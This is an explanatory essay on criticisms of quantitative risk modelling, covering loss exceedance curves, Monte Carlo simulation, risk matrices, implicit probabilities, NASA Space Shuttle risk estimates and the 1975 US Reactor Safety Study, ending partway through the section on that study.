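# Objections to quantitative risk modeling: false precision and inputs that cannot be checked

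## What a simulated loss curve is and what its critics object to

Quantitative risk modeling means estimating in numbers how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Engineers began using it in the 1960s for missiles, airliners and nuclear plants. Insurers now use it for hurricanes and earthquakes, companies for cyberattacks, and some researchers for harm from artificial intelligence.

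A risk simulation usually produces a loss exceedance curve, a graph showing the probability that losses in a period, usually a year, will exceed each possible amount. Loss is on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, so the curve falls from left to right. Other fields call it an F-N curve, a survival function or a Farmer's diagram, and all three names appear in *Risk Analysis Results*, dam-safety guidance from the US Army Corps of Engineers. People use the curve to decide how much insurance to buy, how much money to hold in reserve and whether a safeguard is worth its price. Critics doubt that it can support those decisions when losses are rare and very large.

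### From a scenario to a curve

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave the method its standard form. An analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers produce a list of scenarios, each with a description, a probability and a size of loss. The analyst orders the scenarios from mildest to worst and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total at each scenario is the chance of a loss at least that large.

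A loss curve with only a few scenarios can be calculated by hand. *Risk Curve*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives an example with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and the other kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. If only one of them can happen in a year, the chance of 100 deaths is 0.1% and the chance of at least 10 is 1.1%. Those two points define the curve.

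Because most losses can vary in size, analysts describe the loss as a range. They combine this range with the event's probability using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes.

Suppose a company worries about a single event, the theft of its customer records. Its specialists estimate a 5% chance of this happening in any year. For the loss, they give a 90% interval of $1m to $100m, meaning they believe this range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analyst then has to choose a shape for the distribution, because two end points do not determine one. A common choice in cybersecurity, and the one in the training slides of Actica Consulting's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses can then never fall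 below zero, and the distribution has a long tail of large losses. The median is $10m, which is ten times the lower end of the interval and a tenth of the upper end. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss is ln(100) ÷ 3.29, or 1.40, because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide.

To simulate one year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.05, the theft happens and the computer draws a loss from the lognormal. Otherwise the year's loss is zero. It does this 10,000 times and sorts the years from the most costly to the least. Latchman, in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes*, describes how a modelling firm reads hurricane losses off such a list: the largest loss in 10,000 years has a 0.01% chance per year, and the 40th largest, which the industry calls a 250-year loss, has a 0.4% chance. The 10,000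 years are all versions of the same coming year, not a forecast of the next 10,000 years.

For the stolen records, the curve passes through these points:

| Loss greater than | Chance if the event happens | Chance in any year | Expected count in 10,000 simulated years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 95% | 4.75% | 475 |
| $10m | 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| $100m | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| $1bn | 0.05% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.25 |

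Every figure here comes from multiplication. A 90% interval leaves 5% of losses above its upper end, so a 5% annual chance of a loss gives a 0.25% annual chance of one above $100m. A loss of $1bn is a hundred times the median, which puts it 3.29 standard deviations up the bell curve, where about 0.05% of losses lie. A simulation would return the same numbers with some noise. In 10,000 simulated years, the count above $100m would typically land within five or so of 25, and most runs would contain no billion-dollar year at all. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a commercial tool that uses 1,000 runs; with the inputs above, only two or three simulated years would have losses over $100m. More runs would reduce only the noise.

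Simulation is worth the effort when an insurer covers thousands of buildings under policies with different terms and one storm can hit many of them at once, because no short formula covers that case.

Kaplan and Garrick insisted that the curve itself is the risk and that its average is a poor substitute. The example supports them. A theft costs about $27m on average, so the expected loss is about $1.3m a year, which would alarm few boards. But about 40% of that expected loss comes from the one theft in twenty that costs more than $100m.

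### Randomness in events and ignorance about inputs

Two kinds of uncertainty go into the curve. A bent coin, an example from the statistician Philip Stark's *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022), shows both. Nobody knows how often the coin lands heads, but more tosses would reduce this ignorance, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Even someone who knew the exact rate could not predict the next toss, because the randomness, called aleatory uncertainty, would remain.

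In the worked example, randomness is the uncertainty about whether a theft with a 5% chance happens next year, and ignorance is the uncertainty about whether 5% is the right chance. Suppose the specialists thought 1%, 5% and 9% were equally plausible. The average is 5%, so the single curve still shows a 0.25% chance of losing more than $100m, even though the three values separately give 0.05%, 0.25% and 0.45%. A company that guessed can therefore end up with the same curve as a company with records of a thousand similar firms.

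Kaplan and Garrick saw this difficulty and proposed a family of curves, one for each level of confidence in the inputs. Simulation can do the same in two-dimensional mode, as the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) calls it in *Strengths and limitations*. An outer loop draws the uncertain inputs, and an inner loop simulates the random events for each draw. PBL warns in the same guidance that an analyst may have no reasonable basis for assigning any distribution to an input, in which case the outer loop also relies on guesses.

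People have long disagreed about whether a guess may enter the calculation as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick thought it may, because they used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They explained this with a lottery. Being 63.2% sure of something means being as sure of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a thousand. On this view, probability is meant for exactly those situations where data are scarce. Stark replies that putting judgement and measurement on one scale amounts to claiming that weighing an object on a balance and thinking hard about its weight are equally good methods.

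In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) uses a seemingly trivial problem to show how simulation can mislead. One quantity lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. All that follows is that their product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts. Of the 55 who answered, almost a third wanted to treat it probabilistically, mostly with a simulation that drew each quantity evenly from its range. That procedure concentrates the products in the middle and makes the extremes look unlikely, though nothing in the problem justifies that conclusion.

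In another example, Ferson takes two quantities with well-established distributions and asks how often their product exceeds a threshold. A simulation that treats them as independent gives 6.5%, but if the relation between them is unknown, the true figure could be anything from zero to 25%. Ferson's argument depends on interpreting probabilities as frequencies, which he concedes most theorists no longer do. Someone who interprets them as degrees of belief can accept the 6.5%, but only as a figure calculated from the belief that the two quantities are independent.

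Critics and advocates of Monte Carlo agree that the simulation itself supplies no evidence. Stark calls the method "a substitute for doing an integral" and cites the late statistician David Freedman's remark that to pull a rabbit from a hat, one must first put a rabbit in the hat. Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk adviser who advocates the method, warns in GRC Report's *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* that if the estimates have no basis, the output will have none either and will merely look better in a chart. Running the worked example ten million times would not make the specialists' 5% any better founded.

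### Four objections

Critics often combine several complaints that are better considered separately. A figure can be impossible to test even if it was produced honestly, and the person who produced a testable figure may still have a stake in the answer.

False precision means stating a figure more exactly, or within a narrower range, than the evidence allows. The sharpest objection comes from Stark, who coined the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then concluding that, because the result is quantitative, it must mean something. In Stark's view, some uncertain matters have no probability to estimate, so even a wide range would be misplaced.

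His main case is earthquake hazard analysis, which produces exceedance curves for ground shaking and underlies building codes in many countries. If a region has had a magnitude 8 earthquake about once a century, the method takes the chance to be 1% a year. Stark objects that a past rate is a probability only if some stable random process produced it, and earthquakes cluster in space and time. He compares a group of 100 people in which one will die next year with another group of 100 in which one is named Philip. Both rates are 1%, but people are inclined to ask for "the chance that it is you" only in the first group. He adds that three recent destructive earthquakes struck places that hazard maps had marked as relatively safe. Three such cases cannot refute maps that gave low probabilities rather than zero, but he also cites statistical tests in which random models of seismicity fitted the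 record badly. He objects less to risk estimates for spacecraft and reactors, where engineers know the materials and can test the parts. Defenders reply to the charge of false precision that an analyst can show the imprecision with ranges or a family of curves.

A separate objection is that the models cannot be validated, meaning that their outputs cannot be checked against outcomes that were not used to build them. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that if an analysis predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident at the plant is negligible evidence that the analysis was right. The worked example predicts a less rare event, but its probability is still hard to check. If the chance of losing more than $100m really is 0.25% a year, forty years will pass without such a loss about 90% of the time. If the true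 chance is ten times higher, that will still happen about 36% of the time. A model's inputs can also be impossible to check. An unverifiable input is a number in a risk model that no available data or foreseeable event could confirm or refute.

Since nobody can rerun history to check an estimate, Rae and colleagues asked instead whether different teams get the same answer, which is a weaker test. In benchmark exercises on industrial hazards, several teams received the same source data and estimated the likelihood of the same outcome, civilian deaths from a gas release. Their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and in some cases by as much as a million. Part of the spread arose because the teams could choose their own methods, as analysts can in practice. Disagreement on this scale shows that most of the teams were badly wrong, although agreement would not have proved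 any of them right. Rae and colleagues still believe that well-conducted quantitative analysis probably helps people design safer systems, but they say they cannot demonstrate it. The usual defence is that a reviewer can trace each number back to its evidence even if no event ever tests the total. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, has this in mind when she calls the numbers verifiable.

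Once a figure is published, people tend to stay close to it, however it was reached. This is called anchoring, and Stark, drawing on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, argues that it affects whole disciplines as well as individuals. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, apparently because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and published estimates took about 60 years to climb to the present value. Physicists could at least measure the charge again, but no instrument will correct a board that has got used to a figure of 1 in 40,000. Defenders answer that withholding the figure does not remove the anchor, because anyone who ranks risks or pays for a safeguard is already relying on an unstated number.

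The last objection is to motivated inputs, which are numbers that someone chose or shaded, knowingly or not, because of the answer they produce. A 1978 editorial in *Nature*, which Stark quotes at length, warned that groups find it easy "to bend their calculations to suit their own objectives or prejudices". Rae and colleagues collected flaws from published criticism, peer reviews and their own experience, and one of these is a result that exactly meets an external target. In the worked example, if a regulator wanted the yearly chance of a loss above $100m to be no more than 0.2%, the company could meet that limit just by lowering its estimate of the chance of theft from 5% to 4%, and no one could show that 4% was wrong. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, the safety consultant Keith Miller concludes from twenty years of study that quantitative models leave so much room for this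 that they add no real value. He says the same of the risk matrix, a grid that rates risks by bands of likelihood and impact. The standard answer is that people can challenge written inputs, so shading is easier to catch in a model than in an unexplained verdict.

### Few past events and a decision that depends on the tail

With ordinary losses, data limit these problems. A car insurer that gets its probabilities wrong finds out within a year or two. Catastrophes provide few such corrections or none. The part of the curve that matters for the decision is the far right-hand end, where the estimates depend mostly on the shape the analyst chose.

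The specialists' range ends at $100m, so the estimate for a billion-dollar loss comes from the lognormal curve. If losses beyond $100m instead followed a power law in which a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, the 90% interval and every figure in the table for losses up to $100m would stay the same, but the yearly chance of losing more than $1bn would rise from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 4,000. Unless something capped the losses, the average loss would no longer be finite. Forty years of experience could hardly distinguish the two curves, because the probability of seeing no billion-dollar loss in that time is 99.9% under the lognormal and 99.0% under the power law. An analyst who reports "1 in 40,000" is therefore stating to two figures a number that could be wrong by a factor of ten because of the choice of curve alone. Specialists' ranges also tend to be too narrow, which adds to the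 possible error.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out a more general form of the problem. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. What a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The flaw may be in the background theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh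 assumption. One estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Extra uncertainty could just as well lower a middling probability as raise it, but it tends to raise an estimate already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. The correction therefore hardly matters for a risk of 10% but can dominate one of 1 in 40,000. In the worked example, a 10% chance that the power law is the right shape roughly doubles the risk of a billion-dollar loss, to about 1 in 21,000.

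Some catastrophes are missing from the list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who worries more about the scenarios nobody thought of than about those in the analysis. They agreed, and suggested adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That fact is some evidence for a fleet of reactors with long operating records, but very little for a technology a few years old, where the number assigned to "other" becomes one more input that cannot be checked, and possibly the largest.

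Anchoring and motivated inputs get worse for the same reason. There is no run of events to correct a first estimate, and the people who gain most from a low figure can understate the risk without fear of contradiction. Paté-Cornell draws the opposite lesson from rare disasters, arguing that extreme scenarios belong in the calculation even if their probabilities look small, and that anyone who leaves one out should have to say so. After past disasters, people have excused themselves by saying that the scenario was too unlikely to consider, when the right measures might have limited the damage.

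Stark thinks people are better at ranking risks than at quantifying them. He suggests that a building's owner might ask how best to spend $10m on strengthening it, rather than how to give it a 90% chance of lasting a century.

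## Risk matrices and the numbers hidden in a ranking

Many organisations already do what Stark recommends and rank their risks without quantifying them, usually with a risk matrix. As *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes, people praise the matrix most where they have little or no data, which is also where a simulation depends on guesses. Defenders of simulation reply that a matrix depends on guesses too, and hides them. If they are right, the objections to numbers also apply to rankings.

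*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid with five rows for likelihood, from "almost never" to "almost certain", and four columns for consequence, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Rows score 1 to 5 and columns 1 to 4. A cell's score is 0.4 times the row score plus 0.6 times the column score, and this determines its colour, from green to red. A catastrophe that almost never happens and a marginal harm that is highly likely both score 2.8, so both cells are yellow. Suppose "almost never" means 1 in 1,000 and "highly likely" means 80%. The two risks then have the same expected loss only if the catastrophe costs 800 times as much as the marginal harm. Whoever chose the weights settled such a ratio without having to write it down. Wall found no explanation of the scores or the weights.

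### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined mathematically how well a risk matrix would sort risks whose true probabilities and losses were known. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

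Both faults appear in the simplest matrix, with one boundary at a 10% chance and another at a $10m loss. A risk above both boundaries rates high, a risk above only one rates medium, and a risk above neither rates low.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% chance of losing $11m | high | high | high | $1.21m |
| 9% chance of losing $100m | low | high | medium | $9m |
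| 12% chance of losing $3m | high | low | medium | $0.36m |
| 7% chance of losing $8m | low | low | low | $0.56m |

The 9% chance of losing $100m ranks below the 11% chance of losing $11m, although its expected loss is more than seven times larger. It gets the same rating as a risk with one twenty-fifth of its expected loss. More rows and columns would shrink these errors, but the matrix would still separate some nearly identical risks and group some dissimilar ones.

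Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more likely risks tend to cause smaller losses. Suppose that for every risk a company faces, the chance in per cent and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 15, as they do in the last two rows of the table. A risk rated low then has both figures between 5 and 10, and its expected loss is at least $500,000. A risk rated medium has one figure above 10 and the other below 5, and its expected loss is under $500,000. Whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time. No real company's risks fit this pattern exactly, but the management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that the general pattern is common, because many organisations face a mix of frequent small losses and rare large ones.

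Some errors in risk matrices come from carelessness and would be easy to fix. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, found that most of them coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells stood for less risk than some yellow ones. Cox advised caution rather than abolition, along with a careful explanation of the judgements built into the grid. He also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

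### The probability behind a payment

Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks badly. Defenders of simulation claim more broadly that anyone who makes a choice is already committed to a probability. They can derive that probability when the decision is about money.

Suppose a company pays $2m for a safeguard that removes a possible loss of $500m. Write p for the probability of that loss over the life of the safeguard. For someone who weighs expected loss, the purchase makes sense only if

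p × $500m ≥ $2m, and therefore p ≥ 2 ÷ 500 = 0.4%.

A board that approves the purchase acts as if the risk were at least 1 in 250, even if it insists that nobody can put a number on it. This is an implicit probability, which is the probability, or range of probabilities, that someone's choice commits them to under stated assumptions.

The payment shows only that the board puts p at 0.4% or more. A board would buy the safeguard whether it thought the chance was 0.5% or 40%. A refusal gives an upper limit. If the same board would turn the safeguard down at $10m, it has placed p between 0.4% and 2%. The minimum also depends on the assumptions. It rises to 0.8% if the safeguard removes only half of the risk, and falls to 0.1% if the safeguard brings other benefits worth $1.5m. If the loss would bankrupt the company and the directors therefore count it as five times its dollar amount, the minimum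 is 0.08%.

That last assumption concerns preferences, which Wall thinks the usual account of risk neglects. He adds a fourth question to Kaplan and Garrick's three, about how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes. He simulates the cost of earthquakes over 20 years and shows that, given the same distribution of costs, a manager who regards 20 units as normal should conclude that the risk is significant, while one who regards 28 as normal should not. An observer who saw only their decisions and assumed they had the same preferences would wrongly infer that they disagreed about earthquakes.

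Cox's reversal hardly depends on preferences. In the experiments Wall summarises, people's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, roughly as the loss raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. On that scale, the 9% chance of losing $100m is still two and a half to five times as bad as the 11% chance of losing $11m. The gap is even wider for anyone who especially fears large losses.

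The derivation fails altogether for someone who follows a worst-case rule, comparing options only by their worst outcomes. Such a person would pay $2m, or even $400m, to remove the $500m loss, whether its chance was 1% or one in a billion. We can infer only that they believe the loss is possible. Few people could follow this rule consistently, since almost every activity could conceivably end in disaster, but NASA's managers came close to doing so with the Space Shuttle.

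People may also leave options unranked. If a specialist will say only that p lies between 0.1% and 1%, the expected loss is between $0.5m and $5m, and that range doesn't show whether a $2m safeguard is worth buying. Formal theories such as belief functions allow for this by letting an analyst leave part of a belief unassigned. The board still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, but if it does, an observer can infer only that the board had not ruled out a probability of 0.4%.

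Choosing among safeguards requires less information than deciding whether to pay for one. The building owner in Stark's example has $10m to spend on strengthening and needs to know which work would reduce the expected damage most. If the owner's estimates of earthquake risk are all ten times too high, the order of the options stays the same. So Stark is right that a ranking can be correct even when too little is known to estimate the absolute risk. But the owner would need to estimate the probability of an earthquake to decide whether to spend the $10m at all.

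The defenders' reply therefore holds for people who accept some trade-off between money and risk, and it gives them a bound on the chance. The bound turns a vague disagreement into an argument about whether the chance is above or below 1 in 250. It isn't evidence of what the chance actually is, since a board can pay $2m out of habit or because a competitor did.

### Hubbard's case and the defence of the matrix

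Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *The Failure of Risk Management*, wants organisations to stop using risk matrices entirely. Martin-Vegue, in *An Evening with Doug Hubbard*, reports a 2018 talk in which Hubbard argued that the matrix adds error to decisions and that the way organisations measure risk is their greatest risk. Martin-Vegue gives the example of a company deciding whether to spend one sum on reducing one risk or a different sum on reducing another. Two coloured cells do not show how much risk each sum would remove, so the company cannot use them to choose. Cox makes the same point about allocating resources.

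Hubbard would replace the matrix with calculations based on probabilities. Where data are scarce, specialists would estimate the probabilities after calibration training, which is practice in matching stated confidence to actual accuracy. Some people object that some things cannot be measured. Hubbard replies that anything that matters can be observed in some way, anything observable can be observed in larger or smaller amounts, and anything observed in a range of amounts can be measured. The audience at the talk applied this argument to the damage a cyberattack does to a company's reputation, and soon listed falling sales, a lower share price, more expensive loans and trouble with recruitment.

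The three steps work well for reputation because companies have lost it many times and left records. They help much less with the probability of an event that has never happened. Such an event would be observable, but nobody has the observations needed to estimate how often it will happen. Hubbard's list of recent failures, which includes the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cannot show that matrices were to blame, because it has no count of disasters at organisations that used probabilities. Fukushima also happened in the industry with perhaps the longest tradition of quantitative risk assessment.

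People who use matrices tend to defend them as an aid to conversation. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, says that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and prompts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts most of Cox's findings but compares them to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug. In *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2023) adds that critics blame the matrix for people's misuse of it, and that quantitative consultants also mislead executives by stating risks to three decimal places. He thinks the precautions people choose against a danger such as nuclear war matter more than the figure assigned to it.

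This defence is consistent with Cox's results, because a rating that serves only to start a conversation need not be accurate. It fails when an organisation then uses the colours to decide what to spend money on first. The conversation may also focus on the wrong thing. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, advises safety managers that time spent debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping how an accident could unfold and checking that the critical controls work. Talbot bases his claim about the value of discussion on his experience of workshops, and Hubbard's alternative also needs evidence that it leads to better decisions.

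### How people read "unlikely"

A discussion helps only if the participants mean the same thing by the words on the grid. Wall reports research showing that people attach very different probabilities to these words. They also tend to treat chances below about 5% as zero, which is a serious flaw in a tool for assessing catastrophes, because the rarest risks all fall in that range.

The United Nations climate panel officially defines its probability terms, such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 10% and "very likely" for one above 90%. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked members of the public to read sentences from the panel's reports and give the probabilities they thought the authors meant. The answers differed widely, varied with readers' views on climate change, and were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions. When the researchers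 printed the numerical range beside each term, the answers became more consistent and closer to the definitions.

If one member of a workshop takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and another takes it to mean 30%, they can put a $100m loss in the same cell of a risk matrix without noticing that one's expected loss is $5m and the other's is $30m. An organisation can prevent this by printing a range of probabilities beside each row, but its specialists are then estimating probabilities, only more coarsely than in a simulation. If the rows are left undefined, participants still rely on their own probabilities.

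### Lists and probabilities on the Space Shuttle

For years, managers of NASA's Space Shuttle programme relied on a qualitative list of dangers, which can be tested because two accidents eventually provided some evidence about the odds. Engineers worked out how each part of the hardware could fail and recorded the worst possible result. Parts whose failure could mean the loss of the crew or the vehicle went into category 1, or 1R if they had a backup. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so each one needed a waiver with a written justification.

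According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), these two categories held 2,369 items when the Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986. NASA did not formally rank the items any further. Managers told the Council's committee that all the failures were equally catastrophic and so deserved equal treatment, which is almost a pure worst-case rule. The committee called it illogical to separate probability from decisions about risk, and warned that equal treatment would draw attention away from the most likely failures. Before the accident, category 1 failures had occurred 56 times in flight on the Shuttle's orbiters without ever producing the worst result.

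Managers did set priorities, but they did so outside the list. After the accident, a NASA board picked 90 changes to make before the next flight, without formal reference to the failure analysis. The total later grew to 159. Of 48 mandatory changes to the orbiter, only four were recorded as originating in the failure or hazard analyses. Most of the changes addressed old concerns from flight experience and engineering studies. This supports the defenders' claim that people who decline to rank on paper still rank in practice, although nobody can now recover the probabilities, if any, that the board had in mind.

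The list also did not show the total risk. If the 2,369 failures were independent and each had a one in a million chance of destroying the vehicle on a given flight, the combined chance would be about 1 in 420. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would be about 1 in 42. NASA's analysts later gave this as a reason for changing their methods. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues write that the qualitative approach made it difficult to prioritise risks and impossible to add them up.

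NASA had once used probabilities but gave them up. During the Apollo programme, an analysis put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely at less than 5%. Jones, a NASA engineer, writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's administrator feared such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Jones blames that decision for the Shuttle's dangerous design. But the administrator had some reason to distrust the figure, since Apollo later succeeded in six of seven attempted landings. Either the estimate was far too low, or the alarm it caused helped make the missions safer.

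NASA returned to using probabilities when it planned to launch a space probe carrying plutonium and had to estimate the chance of an accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. For the main engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

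Managers could have checked their figure against the record of solid-fuel rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Every Shuttle had two boosters, so even 1 in 100 per booster means 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials answered that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones reports that a study for the plutonium launch found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40 and then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The US Air Force objected to this "arbitrary assignment of risk levels", which was apparently made at the sponsor's direction.

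These figures are motivated inputs of the kind that critics of quantitative modeling describe, yet they came from NASA, which said it preferred engineering judgement to numerical probability. Avoiding formal analysis did not prevent false precision, and it left NASA with a number that nobody had derived. However, the Air Force and Feynman could expose the figures only because someone had written them down, and the exposure did not stop Challenger from flying.

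Unusually, these estimates could be checked against events. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident did little to show which estimate was right, because 24 successes in a row had a 79% chance if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight and were almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was far more informative. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but only 1 in 4,000 under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. One accident was enough to discredit an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, though it could not have shown whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 50.

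NASA's later estimates suggest that even the engineers were too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model from the end of the programme to estimate the risk at earlier milestones. A newspaper account of the study, reposted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), gave the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16 and 1 in 90 by 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites 1 in 12 for the first flight, from the same line of work. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped mainly after the two accidents, when engineers had learned from them what to fix.

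These estimates also come from models, and they benefit from hindsight. If the newspaper's figures are right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 7%, so either NASA had been lucky or the estimates are somewhat high. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time". That is too generous, given the booster record, but even a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have put the risk about five times too low, Benjamin and colleagues calculate, because it would have missed or underrated the failures that the two accidents later revealed. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50, which is still much closer than 1 in 100,000.

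Quantitative assessment did not prevent the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. A 1998 assessment had put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 234 per flight. The 2009 model put it at 1 in 85, with a 90% interval from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, and Hamlin and colleagues note that this agrees well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement does not validate the model, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built it. The two figures also measure different risks, since the 1 in 85 applies to the vehicle after decades of repairs, while the 1 in 65 is an average that includes all the earlier, more dangerous versions.

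The model's ranking of dangers was more useful than its total. Three years earlier, debris striking the vehicle during launch had been the largest risk, at 1 in 250. By 2009 it had fallen to third, at 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues credit half the improvement to reduced foam loss and half to inspection, repair and rescue in orbit. Strikes by meteoroids and orbital debris were now the largest risk, at 1 in 277, and made up nearly a third of the total risk.

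## The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975

While NASA was listing the Shuttle's dangers, the US nuclear authorities were trying to calculate the risks of reactors. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how often a reactor would have a serious accident and how many people the accident would kill. About 60 people spent three years and $4m on the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over regulation from the AEC, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number.

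The AEC wanted good news about reactor safety. Its 1957 study had estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished 1965 update had raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. Neither gave a credible probability of such an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes failed earlier attempts to estimate one. One contractor estimated a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, while another method gave chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. General Electric estimated the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Independent experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and an AEC adviser complained of "fake probabilities".

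### From a broken pipe to a curve of deaths

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the core melts if all cooling fails. Only a melted core can release large amounts of radioactivity. Rasmussen's team therefore used two kinds of diagram to search for the most likely ways a core could melt.

An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next. In the team's simplified example, a large cooling pipe breaks. The outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether other equipment removes radioactivity from the air, and whether the containment building holds. Each can succeed or fail, which makes 16 paths, but nothing else can run without power, which rules out about half of them. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of the events along it. If such a pipe broke once in 10,000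 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling failed once in 100 attempts, the two would happen together once in a million reactor-years.

Emergency cooling has rarely been needed in a real emergency, so nobody can look up how often it fails. A fault tree breaks such a failure down into its possible causes. For example, safety equipment loses power if either its alternating current or its direct current fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if both the grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The analyst keeps breaking down causes until they are pump failures, valve failures and human errors for which records exist. Many of these records came from other industries, and the team thought that for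 most failure rates the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. They gave each rate a lognormal distribution and used Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the resulting uncertainty in the whole system's chance of failure.

To get from melted cores to deaths, the team combined each type of radioactive release with weather records and with census figures for the people living downwind. This gave 140,000 combinations, each with a probability and a number of deaths. From these the team drew a loss exceedance curve:

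| Event | Chance per year, one reactor | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

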